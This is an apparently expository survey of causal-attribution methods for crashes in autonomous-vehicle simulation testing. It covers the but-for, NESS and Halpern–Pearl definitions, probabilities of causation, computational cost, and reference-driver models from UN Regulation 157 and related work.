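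The verdict also depends on the order in which the agents act. If they act at the same time, S is responsible only if one of its actions would have prevented the crash whatever B did. If S had to choose its braking before it knew whether B would cut in 5 m or 20 m ahead, no choice would guarantee safety, and only B, which could have stayed in its lane, would be responsible. This would be too lenient for a test of S, because it would excuse S for avoidable crashes just because B could have made a worse manoeuvre. But Jiang and Naumov mainly study agents that act in turn and know all earlier actions. An agent is then responsible if, given those earlier actions, it could have prevented the crash whatever later agents did. If B cuts in 20 m ahead, and S then responds and B makes no further move, prompt braking guarantees safety. Both cars are then responsible, which matches the result of the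 but-for test.

### The NESS test

The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", combines the two ideas. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* traces it to a 1985 article by Richard Wright, who built on work by Hart and Honoré and by Mackie. One reason for the test is that the but-for test sometimes identifies no cause. Suppose two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither fire is a cause, because the other would have burned the house anyway, but courts reject that conclusion.

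Under the NESS test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. Each fire is sufficient on its own, so each is a cause.

Beckers makes this precise with structural equations. A set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the equation for that outcome gives the same result whatever values the remaining variables take. In the original crash, the equation for C depends on three variables, and their actual values were M = 1, G = 5 and N = 8.3. Together they guarantee a collision, and each is needed:

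- Without M = 1, B might have stayed in its lane.
- Without G = 5, S might have had more room.
- Without N = 8.3, S might have needed less than 5 m.

Beckers then follows the chain backwards. S's delay fixed G, and its braking strength fixed N, so both are causes of the collision.

The range of possible values matters here too. If S can never brake harder than 8 m/s², N can never be less than 6.25 m, so M = 1 and G = 5 guarantee the crash and S's braking strength is no longer a cause. If B cuts in 5 m ahead, G can never be more than 5 m. Since N is still at least 6.25 m, the lane change is sufficient on its own. No sufficient set then needs anything that S did, so none of S's actions count as causes under the NESS test.

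Halpern's main objection is that legal writers never define "sufficient". In his example, a woman drinks poisoned tea and dies. The poison and her drinking it are not a sufficient set unless we also rule out that she was immune or received an antidote, and he wonders where such a list of conditions would stop. Structural equations largely solve this problem by limiting the list to the variables in the model, but somebody still has to choose those variables. In the crashes discussed here, the NESS test and the but-for test identify the same causes. They differ when a backup cause would have produced the outcome anyway, and such cases also led to the Halpern–Pearl definitions.

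### Probabilities from repeated runs

If a simulator records its random draws, the tester can repeat a crash with one change and get a definite answer. Without those records, or for a large batch of runs, the answer is a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, use two main measures. Applied to B's lane change, they are:

- The probability of necessity, PN, is the probability that there would have been no crash if B had stayed in its lane, given that B changed lanes and there was a crash.
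- The probability of sufficiency, PS, is the probability that there would have been a crash if B had changed lanes, given that B stayed in its lane and there was no crash.

In an invented example, a tester generates 1,000 sets of random draws for sensor errors and traffic, and runs the simulation twice with each set, once with B's lane change and once without.

| Result for the same random draws (invented) | Number of sets |
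|---|---|
| Crash only if B changes lanes | 270 |
| Crash in both runs | 30 |
| Crash only if B stays in its lane | 10 |
| No crash in either run | 690 |

B's lane change led to 300 crashes, 270 of which do not happen when B stays in its lane, so PN is 270/300, or 0.90. A lane change would have caused a crash in 270 of the 960 runs in which B stayed in its lane and no crash occurred, so PS is 270/960, or about 0.28. The lane change was therefore usually necessary for the crashes that followed it, but most lane changes do not lead to a crash.

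The tester can do the same for S. Suppose 240 of the 300 crashes disappear when B still changes lanes but S reacts after 1 s instead of 1.5 s. PN for S's delay is then 240/300, or 0.80. The two values of PN add up to 1.7 because both actions were necessary in many of these crashes.

PS describes what B's lane change does to S with its usual delay, while the sufficiency test requires trying other responses by S. In the invented data, the quicker S still crashed in 60 of the 300 cases. B's lane change can have been sufficient over a range of responses that includes the quicker reaction only in those 60 cases, and a still quicker S, or one that steered, might have avoided some of those crashes too.

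Using the same random draws in both runs helps a great deal. If the tester had made 1,000 runs with the lane change and another 1,000 with fresh draws and no lane change, they would have only two crash rates, say 30% and 4%. Tian and Pearl show how to calculate limits on PN and PS from such rates, provided that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups. Here PN is between 1 − 0.04/0.30, or 0.87, and 1, and PS is between 0.27 and 0.31. The lower limits are the exact values if a lane change can never prevent a crash. In the invented data it prevented ten, perhaps because B slowed S down before S reached a stopped lorry further on.

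Crash rates from ordinary traffic can be much more misleading, because drivers choose when to change lanes. Tian and Pearl give the example of an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it, which suggests that the drug was necessary for only one in eight of the deaths among those who took it. But among patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 2 of every 1,000 users and 28 of every 1,000 non-users died. Together, the two sets of figures imply that every user who died would have survived without the drug, since the patients who were going to die anyway had all avoided it. A tester who uses recorded traffic would need to know whether drivers change lanes mainly when it is safe.

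Researchers have extended these measures to outcomes with several grades, which suits collisions of different severity. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) bounds the probability that the outcome would have had any other grade, and the probability that it would have had one particular other grade. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) also covers causes with several values, such as a choice between braking, steering and doing nothing.

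### Combining the two verdicts

S's behaviour as a whole was necessary for the crash exactly when B's was not sufficient, provided both tests use the same alternatives for S. In practice, a tester often applies the but-for test to a single feature, such as S's delay, and the sufficiency test to everything S could have done. The equivalence may then fail.

Suppose that B pulls out and stops abruptly 30 m ahead. S would need 33 m to stop, so braking immediately would not have prevented the crash, and S's delay in braking was not necessary for it. But S could have steered around B if it had reacted within about 0.6 s, so B's manoeuvre was not sufficient for the crash. If the tester changed only one thing at a time, they would miss this, because S had to both react sooner and steer.

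Suppose that B cuts in 12 m ahead at its usual 10 m/s and S can only brake. Immediate braking would have prevented the crash, so S's delay was necessary for it. But if the sufficiency test considers only reaction times of 1 s or more, S has at most 2 m left when it brakes, and B's cut-in is sufficient. Both verdicts can be true only because the tester allowed S to react immediately in the first test but not in the second.

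| | B's manoeuvre was not sufficient | B's manoeuvre was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| **S's delay was necessary** | B cuts in 20 m ahead. The crash is evidence against S, although B also caused it. | B cuts in 12 m ahead. The tester should settle on one range of responses before counting the crash. |
| **S's delay was not necessary** | B stops dead 30 m ahead. The tester should check what else S could have done before excusing it. | B cuts in 5 m ahead. The collision should not count against S, but the slow reaction and the harder impact may. |

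## What do the Halpern–Pearl definitions add?

The but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome anyway. Suppose a pedestrian runs across a two-lane road. S is approaching in the first lane, car B is almost alongside in the second, and neither brakes. S hits the pedestrian at 3.0 s. If S had braked, the pedestrian would have run into the second lane, and B would have hit them at 3.4 s.

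Five variables describe this accident, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- SD: S drives on without braking.
- BD: B drives on without braking.
- SH: S hits the pedestrian.
- BH: B hits the pedestrian.
- P: the pedestrian gets hit.

The equations are:

- SD = u₁, BD = u₂
- SH = SD
- BH = 1 if BD = 1 and SH = 0; otherwise BH = 0
- P = 1 if SH = 1 or BH = 1; otherwise P = 0

In the actual run, both cars drive on, so SH = 1, BH = 0 and P = 1. Setting SD to 0 removes S's action, so SH becomes 0, but BH becomes 1 and P stays at 1. Setting BD to 0 also leaves P at 1, because S still hits the pedestrian. Under the but-for test, neither car caused the accident, even though S hit the pedestrian.

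The tester could describe the outcome as "hit at 3.0 s", which would make S's driving a but-for cause. But such exact descriptions also make trivial details count as causes, such as the passenger's weight, discussed earlier.

### The modified definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition of actual causation for such cases in 2001 and updated it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified its central condition. The paper's main example has the same structure as the accident above. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have.

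In the notation below, E is the structural model, u is the context and φ is the outcome. X stands for one or more variables, and x for their actual values. The expression (E, u) ⊨ φ means that φ is true in that model and context. Square brackets contain interventions, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not occur. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** (E, u) ⊨ X = x and (E, u) ⊨ φ. The candidate cause and the outcome both occurred.
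- **AC2:** There are a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (E, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. With the variables in W held at their actual values, changing X prevents the outcome.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

W is the contingency. If W is empty and X is a single variable, the definition reduces to the but-for test.

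In the pedestrian accident, let X be SD and let W contain only BH, whose actual value is 0. Setting SD to 0 gives SH = 0, and the tester holds BH at 0, so P = 0 and S's driving on is a cause. The same argument does not work for B, because whatever the tester holds at its actual value, setting BD to 0 leaves SH at 1 and the pedestrian still gets hit.

In the AC2 intervention, S brakes and B drives on without hitting the pedestrian in its path, which could not happen on a real road. A tester could produce this in a simulator by switching off contact between B and the pedestrian. Such a run isolates S's contribution but does not predict what would have happened if S had braked. The but-for test is still the right one for that prediction, and it shows that better braking by S alone would not have saved the pedestrian.

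### Two impacts at once

Now suppose that S and B hit a motorcycle at the same moment from opposite sides, and that either impact alone would have knocked it over. Let SI be 1 if S hits the motorcycle, BI be 1 if B hits it, and F be 1 if it falls. The equation is F = 1 if SI = 1 or BI = 1.

Neither impact is a but-for cause, because the motorcycle still falls if only one of them is changed. Holding variables at their actual values does not make either impact a cause by itself here, because BI was 1 and the motorcycle falls whenever BI is 1. Under the modified definition, the cause is therefore the pair SI = 1 and BI = 1, since changing both prevents the fall. Halpern calls each member of such a pair "part of a cause".

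Under the two older definitions, each impact is a cause by itself. These definitions allow the tester to set other variables to values they did not actually take, so one can suppose that B missed the motorcycle and then apply the but-for test to S. Without further restrictions, far too many things would count as causes. In the pedestrian accident, one could suppose that S braked, and B's driving on would then look like a cause. The older definitions therefore split AC2 into two parts. They divide all the variables that the equations determine into a group Z, which includes X, and a group W.

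- **AC2(a):** There are settings x′ and w, where w need not be actual, such that (E, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC2(b), original:** For every subset Z′ of Z, with actual values z, (E, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ. The outcome must still occur when X has its actual value, even if any of the variables in Z are put back to their actual values.
- **AC2(b), updated:** The same must hold if only some of the variables in W take the values in w.

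AC2(b) rules out B as a cause in the pedestrian accident. If S brakes and B drives on, but BH is reset to its actual value of 0, the pedestrian is unharmed, so B's driving on fails the condition.

An example from Hopkins and Pearl prompted the update. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots another gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C loads and shoots. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death because it lets us suppose that B shot and C did not, in which case the death depends on A's loading. The updated definition also requires that the prisoner still die if we suppose only that C did not shoot. He would survive, since B did not shoot either, so A's loading is not a cause under the updated definition.

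The table compares the three definitions. In its last row, a lamp lights if at least two of three switches are in the same position. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the first seems irrelevant.

| Case | Original (2001) | Updated (2005) | Modified (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S hits a pedestrian whom B would have hit | S is a cause, B is not | S is a cause, B is not | S is a cause, B is not |
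| S and B hit a motorcycle at once | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is part of a cause |
| A loads a gun that B does not fire | A's loading is a cause | It is not | It is not |
| The first switch differs from the other two | Its position is a cause | Its position is a cause | It is not |

Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older ones. The reverse is not true, as the last two rows show.

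The modified definition is more practical for testing because the log already contains every value the tester holds fixed. The older definitions also require assumptions about what other agents could have done. Halpern gives the example of two companies that dump 100 kg and 60 kg of pollutant into a river, where 80 kg is enough to kill the fish. Under the older definitions, the second company is a cause if the first could have dumped between 21 and 79 kg, but not if the first could only have dumped 0 or 100 kg. Under the modified definition, only the first company is a cause in both cases.

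A tester who uses the modified definition should count parts of causes as well as whole causes. Otherwise S and B would each be cleared of the motorcycle accident because of the other, just as they are under the but-for test. Halpern observes that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes under his definition. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility addresses how to grade a part against a whole cause.

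### The original crash again

When B cuts in 20 m ahead of S, B's lane change and S's 1.5 s reaction delay are both but-for causes of the collision, and therefore causes under all three definitions. Under these definitions, S is not excused, but it has not been shown to have driven badly. If S had reacted in 1.2 s, barely too slow to avoid the collision, its delay would be just as much a cause.

The modified definition does improve on the but-for test in the earlier case where B stops dead 30 m ahead and S could have avoided the crash only by both reacting sooner and steering. Because X can contain several variables, S's delay and choice to brake together meet all three conditions, so each is part of a cause.

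### Ranking worlds by how normal they are

In another example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison someone's coffee, a bodyguard puts in an antidote anyway, and the intended victim survives. Either the absence of poison or the antidote would have been enough for survival, so the equation has the same form as the one for the motorcycle accident. Yet most people would say that each impact helped cause the fall, and few would say that the antidote caused the survival. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) conclude that actual causation must depend on something besides the equations, and propose that it also depends on what people regard as normal.

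They add a ranking of "worlds" to the model. A world assigns a value to every variable that the equations determine, and s ⪰ s′ means that world s is at least as normal as world s′. Some worlds may not be comparable at all. "Normal" can refer to what usually happens, to moral or legal rules, or to how a machine should work. The definition of a cause then changes in two ways:

- The world that results from the interventions in AC2, called the witness, must be at least as normal as the actual world.
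- If several causes pass this test, the one with the most normal witness ranks highest.

In the antidote case, the witness is a world with poison and no antidote. This world is more normal than the actual world in one respect and less normal in the other, so the two are not comparable and the antidote is not a cause.

For the crash between S and B, the witness for S's delay is a world in which B cuts in and S reacts in, say, 1 s. If a competent driver reacts that quickly, this world is more normal than the actual one, and the delay remains a cause. But if 1.5 s is an ordinary reaction time and anything below 1.17 s is exceptional, every witness is less normal than the actual world. S's delay is then no longer a cause, while B's lane change still is, provided that staying in lane is at least as normal as cutting in. The plain definition could not excuse S, and the ranking does so only because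 someone has already decided how quickly S should react.

People do seem to judge causes this way. Halpern and Hitchcock describe an experiment by Knobe and Fraser in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist, who then runs out. Only assistants were allowed to take pens. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants gave an average of 2.2 to the claim that the professor caused the problem and −1.2 to the same claim about the assistant. Sytsma, Livengood and Rose repeated the experiment on a scale from 1 to 7, and the scores were 4.05 for the professor and 2.51 for the assistant. When they changed the story so that the professor was also allowed to take pens, the professor's score fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done nothing different.

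This comparative effect could distort a test. In another of Halpern and Hitchcock's examples, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Anne's negligence ranks above Bob's act as a cause if Bob was merely careless, but below it if he was malicious. Many test programs make B behave as dangerously as possible to provoke a crash. If the tester treated such behaviour like malice, S's slow reaction would rank lower as a cause in the runs designed to expose it. It would be safer to judge S's reaction by the same standard however B drives.

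Halpern and Hitchcock anticipate the objection that norms make causation subjective, value-laden and vague. They reply that the equations remain objective, and that "actual causation is the wrong place to look for objectivity", because people use it mainly to assign responsibility. They also argue that rankings are open to rational criticism, as when a lawyer has to defend one in court. But the framework gives little help in choosing between rankings. By changing the ranking, Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce four conflicting philosophical views of whether a neighbour who fails to water someone's flowers caused them to die.

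The norms must also be independent of the causal verdict. A limit on reaction time or following distance qualifies, but "Do not cause collisions" does not, because we would have to decide what caused the collision before we could tell whether S obeyed it.

Du and Chen, who use the modified definition in their auditing method, keep the norms separate and check each agent against a declared list of duties. When they changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the verdict on culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. The choice of norm therefore strongly affects the verdict under either approach, but a separate list makes it easier to see which part of the verdict depends on that choice.

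### Verdicts depend on the choice of variables

The model of the pedestrian accident needed the variables SH and BH. If it contained only SD, BD and P, with P = 1 whenever either car drives on, it would have the same form as the motorcycle model. S and B would then each be part of a cause, even though B never touched anyone.

Adding variables can also determine which impact counts as a cause. Suppose someone adds a variable SO to the motorcycle model, where SO is 1 if S hits the motorcycle and B does not. The equation for the fall becomes F = 1 if BI = 1 or SO = 1. The motorcycle falls in exactly the same circumstances as before. But SO was actually 0, and if the tester holds it at 0 and removes B's impact, the motorcycle stays up. B's impact is now a cause by itself. S's impact is neither a cause nor part of one, because removing it still leaves B's. The company that built S could therefore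 clear it by adding one variable, without changing the physics.

Halpern discusses the same manoeuvre with a forest fire, a dropped match and lightning, and considers it an advantage. He argues that if the model contains a variable only for fires that the match started alone, the modeller cared only about whether lightning was to blame. In his survey of cause, responsibility and blame, he adds that there need not be one right model, and that it is better to argue over models than over the meaning of "cause".

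That answer is reasonable for a court, where both sides can challenge a model, but less satisfying for a test program that classifies thousands of crashes without anyone looking at them. Testers can reduce the problem by fixing the variables before the runs and giving every agent the same set of variables. If the motorcycle model also had a variable for B hitting the motorcycle alone, S and B would both be causes.

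### Definitions built on textbook examples

Each new version of the definition responded to counterexamples to the previous one. Khan and Soutchanski (2019), in *Towards A Logical Account of Epistemic Causality*, cite critics who say that researchers develop such definitions on a handful of simple stories and then check them against their intuitions about the same stories. They add that even the later versions have trouble with backup causes.

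They favour starting from a sequence of actions and working backwards. In their example, hackers can corrupt a driverless car's collision-avoidance system, after which any turn damages the car. If the car turns and is damaged, the turn is the action that made "damaged" true. It could do so only because the system was already corrupt, so the search moves back to the action that corrupted it. Causality in this sense does not require the outcome to depend on the cause, since another action might have had the same effect.

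Halpern says that he knows no convincing way to prove that a definition is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful. The Halpern–Pearl definition has some separate support from its agreement with the NESS test. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a definition based on that test is equivalent to the Halpern–Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered. This support is limited because lawyers developed the NESS test for much the same puzzles, such as the two fires that merge.

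*Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) describes an ongoing cycle of proposed definitions and counterexamples, in which Halpern and Pearl's account remains the most influential and some authors have given up on a single definition. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) builds a more general definition from the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because the modified version is the simplest to state and the easiest to work with. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) combines the approaches in a counterfactual definition for sequences of actions that partly follows the modified version.

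For a tester, these disputes matter only in some crashes. If changing one thing S did would have prevented the crash, S is a cause under all three Halpern–Pearl definitions. The definitions can differ on whether S is a cause when no such change would have prevented the crash, for example because there was a backup or simultaneous cause. It would be sensible to have a person review those crashes.

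### The cost of checking

To show that S is not a cause, the tester has to rule out every contingency. A model with 20 other variables has 2²⁰, or about a million, sets of variables to hold fixed. At one second per run, trying them all would take 12 days for one alternative to what S did.

Computer scientists classify such problems by how hard they become in the worst case. For a problem in the class NP, it is easy to check a proposed solution, but there may be no fast way to find one. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. The results, from Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, and from Halpern's 2015 paper, are:

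- **Original definition:** NP-complete if every variable has only two values, and Σ₂ᴾ-complete in general. Σ₂ᴾ is one level harder than NP, because even checking a proposed contingency against AC2(b) involves a search through many subsets.
- **Updated definition:** D₂ᴾ-complete. The tester has to solve one problem at the level of Σ₂ᴾ and another, about minimality, that is the mirror image of such a problem.
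- **Modified definition:** NP-complete for a cause with one variable, and D₁ᴾ-complete in general. D₁ᴾ combines a problem in NP (does some contingency work?) with the mirror image of one (is there no smaller cause?).

Checking for actual causes is often faster in practice than the worst case suggests. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) translates the modified definition into a logical formula, so that standard solvers can search for a contingency without trying every set. In *From Checking to Inference*, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) recast the task as an optimisation problem. In models with more than 8,000 variables, they could check a suspected cause in seconds and, when given no suspect, find causes in minutes. For comparison, they mention a 95-factor model of a 2002 mid-air collision in Germany.

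These solvers require variables with two values and a complete set of equations, which a driving simulator does not provide. Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2025), in *Searching for Actual Causes*, therefore developed a search that needs only a way to test interventions, such as a simulator. It starts with single changes and records those that prevent the outcome. It then repeatedly extends the most promising of the others by changing one more variable or holding one more fixed. If the simulator is random, it repeats only the runs whose result is still unclear. The search can miss causes, and someone has to write a formula for how close each run came to preventing the outcome. For driving, the formula might use the smallest gap between the cars. The researchers tested their method on a security model with several attackers and on small random models, but not on traffic.

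Du and Chen search exhaustively, and the computing time doubles with each additional candidate. In one second, they can handle about eight candidates, which is enough for a few cars with one or two decisions each but not for a busy junction.

Some researchers choose the but-for test because it takes less computation. Aryan, Chockler and Mousavi make this choice in *Causal Liability in Autonomous Systems*, which presents a method for dividing liability among the suppliers of a system's parts. Chockler also helped to establish how hard the Halpern–Pearl definitions are to compute. They replace one or more faulty parts with parts that meet the specification and check whether the failure disappears. They treat third parties as outside conditions, and if these are enough to cause the failure, no part of the system is liable.

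In the pedestrian accident, treating B as an outside condition changes the verdict. Replacing S's faulty braking then does not save the pedestrian, and S's suppliers owe nothing. If the model includes B's impact, S is a cause under the modified definition.

### Continuous motion

Halpern assumes in his 2015 paper that there are finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, whereas cars steer, brake and move continuously. With time steps of 0.1 s, 3 s of driving by two cars requires 120 variables for steering and braking alone, each with many possible values. The contingencies can also become physically impossible. If the tester changes S's braking at 1.0 s but keeps its recorded position at 2.0 s, S has to jump along the road.

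One remedy is to run the full simulation but apply the definition only to a few summary variables, such as whether each car braked and whom it hit, as the models above do. This works well for collisions, which happen at a definite moment. It works less well when a car follows another too closely for ten minutes, since any threshold for "too closely" or "too long" is partly arbitrary. For a similar reason, Du and Chen exclude harms that build up without a clear threshold.

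*On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) defines causes where quantities change continuously as well as through separate actions, but it covers only the primary cause of simple conditions. It notes that Halpern and Peters have extended structural equations to continuous variables.

Aryan and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by replacing components instead of values. In one example, an emergency braking system's radar gives false readings. They replace it with one that works as specified, whose readings follow from the situation, so nobody has to choose an alternative value for each moment. A tester could do the same with S's driving, given a specification of how S should have driven.

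## What behaviour should the system under test be compared with?

A reference driver, the model of careful driving introduced earlier, can supply such a specification. It controls S's car in a counterfactual run, while B repeats the path it took in the original crash. The collision counts against S if the reference driver avoids it, but not if the reference driver crashes too.

Xiao and colleagues use this test for CARS, their program for generating dangerous traffic. With b for B's path and D for the reference driver, their formula is:

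attr(b) = 1 if C(S, b) = 1 and C(D, b) = 0; otherwise attr(b) = 0

C(S, b) is 1 if S collides when B follows path b, and C(D, b) is 1 if the reference driver would collide if it were in S's place. The collision is attributable to S when attr(b) is 1.

Comparing S with a reference driver is a but-for test with the alternative fixed in advance, so it avoids the vagueness of "if S had braked sooner". Testers who use the same reference driver in the same simulator should reach the same verdict, though someone has to decide how well that driver drives.

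### When the reference driver crashes too

Suppose the reference driver reacts 0.75 s after B changes lanes and then brakes at 6 m/s², as hard as S did. It gets 7.5 m closer to B before it brakes and another 8.3 m closer while it slows to B's speed, so it needs 15.8 m. It avoids the crash in the 20 m cut-in, so that crash counts against S.

If B cuts in 12 m ahead, the reference driver has only 4.5 m left when it starts to brake, and it hits B at 6.8 m/s. S, which takes 1.5 s to react, hits B at the full 10 m/s. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so S's crash has more than twice the energy. The formula leaves out this difference because both cases end in a crash.

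| Gap when B cuts in | S hits B at | Reference driver hits B at | Counts against S? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | No |
| 12 m | 10 m/s | 6.8 m/s | No |
| 15 m | 10 m/s | 3.2 m/s | No |
| 16 m | 9.4 m/s | No collision | Yes |
| 20 m | 6.3 m/s | No collision | Yes |

The test does not count the 15 m crash against S, even though S hits B 6.8 m/s faster than the reference driver does. It does count the 20 m crash, where the difference is only 6.3 m/s. A tester who records both impact speeds can report the 12 m and 15 m crashes separately, as collisions that S did not cause but made worse.

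### The two drivers in UN Regulation 157

Two widely used reference drivers come from the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without the driver's input, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An annex divides dangerous situations into preventable and unpreventable ones, depending on whether a simulated "competent and careful human driver" would crash. It deals with three situations: another car cuts in, the car ahead brakes suddenly, or the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle. The annex offers two driver models as guidance. For a cut-in, they work as follows:

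| | Model 1 | Model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a reaction | B's centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane | B is moving towards S's path, and the gap is shorter than a calculated safe distance |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Hardest braking | About 7.6 m/s², reached after 0.6 s | 6 m/s², reached after about 0.5 s |
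| Steering | None | None |

Model 1 doesn't react until B has moved more than 0.375 m sideways, because drivers normally wander that much. After a fixed delay, it brakes only if S would reach B in less than 2 s. The faster B moves sideways, the more distance Model 1 needs to avoid a crash. Suppose the lanes are 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m wide, so B reaches the lane marking when its centre has moved 0.85 m. If B moves sideways at 1 m/s, the delay starts about half a second before B reaches the marking, and Model 1 avoids the crash if B is at least 16 m ahead when it reaches the marking. At 2 m/s, B must be almost 19 m ahead.

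The Fuzzy Safety Model brakes in proportion to the danger. It calculates two numbers between 0 and 1. The critical number, CFS, measures how close a collision is. If S is not yet braking and is approaching B at w m/s, CFS depends on two distances:

- safe distance = 0.75w + w² / (2 × 4)
- unsafe distance = 0.75w + w² / (2 × 6)

CFS is 0 at or above the safe distance, 1 below the unsafe distance, and changes linearly in between. When CFS is above 0, the model's target deceleration is 4 + 2 × CFS m/s². For S and B, w is 10, so the safe distance is 20 m and the unsafe distance is 15.8 m, the same limit as before. At 18 m, CFS is 0.48 and the target deceleration is about 5 m/s². The regulation also makes the braking build up gradually, which raises the shortest gap at which the model can avoid B to about 18 m, but the verdict on the 20 m cut-in stays the same.

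The proactive number, PFS, measures whether S could still stop if B braked at 7 m/s². When CFS is 0, the model brakes at 4 × PFS m/s², which can make it react very early. Suppose both cars are 4.5 m long and B is 50 m ahead, still in its own lane but drifting towards S at 0.3 m/s. B would then reach S's path before S had passed it, so the model treats the drift as a possible cut-in. PFS is about 0.64, and the model brakes at 2.5 m/s².

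The tester can also use RSS as a reference driver by replacing S with a car that responds as RSS requires. With the 1 s response time and 6 m/s² braking used earlier, this car needs 18.3 m to avoid a collision, so it also avoids B when B cuts in at 20 m but hits B when B cuts in at 12 m.

### Do competent drivers behave like these models?

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a slower car had cut in and the driver behind had braked just in time. The researchers removed the driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let each model take over. The car that cut in repeated its recorded path. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 cases ended in a crash.

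Model 1 crashed in three cases that the real drivers had survived. It braked in 34 cases, and in 27 of those it braked later than the driver had. The median difference across the 34 cases was 0.5 s. In all three crashes, the other car had moved sideways quickly, which is when a fixed delay does the most harm. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the real driver in 28 of the 38 cases, with a median difference of 0.7 s. In five cases it braked more than 2 s earlier, and it once braked for a car two lanes away.

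The human drivers had no crashes partly because the researchers studied only near-crashes. This selection matters little, since only three of the 685 recorded events they started from were crashes. The drivers were also not chosen for their skill. Two-thirds were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they drove about as safely as average drivers or somewhat less so. But the sample is small and excludes drivers who were distracted or swerved.

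The study gives testers good reason to doubt that S should be excused for a crash whenever Model 1 also crashes, because an ordinary attentive driver might still have avoided the collision. Comparing S with the Fuzzy Safety Model could instead require S to drive better than the human standard requires. That model may already have slowed down for a harmless drift when the real cut-in begins, and so avoid a crash that a careful human could not have avoided.

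Olleja and colleagues suggest that the models should account for urgency, for example through the other car's sideways speed. The robotaxi company Waymo has a reference model that does something similar. It represents an unimpaired driver who always watches the conflict and whose reaction time depends on how quickly events depart from what the driver expected.

### What the 2026 rules require

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and Regulation 157 remains a separate instrument. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They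 do this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than by passing a fixed set of tests.

The law firm Sidley reviewed the draft global technical regulation a few months before the vote, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). According to the review, the draft set no numerical limits. It required that the system's driving not cause a collision, and that the system try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. A yes-or-no comparison with a reference driver addresses only the first requirement. For the second, the tester also needs the impact speeds.

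The forum is still working on guidance about what "competent and careful" means. According to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, one draft describes the phrase as a general concept and says manufacturers should explain how they apply it. They may use a reference driver, an approach based on the system's behaviour or a combination, and the draft does not presume that any of these is better. The forum may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

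EU authorities test and approve a vehicle before its maker can sell it, while US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The EU also has its own rules for fully automated vehicles, but in March 2026 the US had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving. Sidley considered it almost certain that the US would not copy the UN text into its own regulations.

Two manufacturers could therefore choose different reference drivers and reach different verdicts on the same crash. A tester should name the reference driver and its parameters in every report, and preferably choose them before seeing the results.

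### How often the choice changes the verdict

The tests of CARS give some idea of how often reference drivers disagree. At each time step, CARS scores the vehicles around the tested car on 13 features, such as distance and closing speed, and picks the most threatening one as the adversary, but it switches to another vehicle only if that vehicle has ranked first for five steps in a row. A model trained on recorded traffic then controls the adversary. Xiao and colleagues refined this model by rewarding it for approaching and hitting the tested car.

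No term in the reward refers to a reference driver. The researchers applied the reference drivers afterwards, to 408 collisions in city traffic. They used the Fuzzy Safety Model as their main reference and checked the results with RSS and with CC-JP, a model of a careful and competent driver from Japan's car manufacturers' association, which also provided the background to Model 1. Collisions that a reference driver avoided count against the tested car, and the table shows their share for each reference driver.

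| Source of the collisions | Fuzzy Safety Model | CC-JP | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARS, city traffic | 88.7% | 79.7% | 97.1% |
| SafeSim, city traffic | 44.8% | 44.8% | 44.8% |
| Bezier-CAT, city traffic | 21.1% | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| STRIVE, city traffic | 7.3% | 5.8% | 6.1% |
| CARS, Chinese highways | 76.4% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
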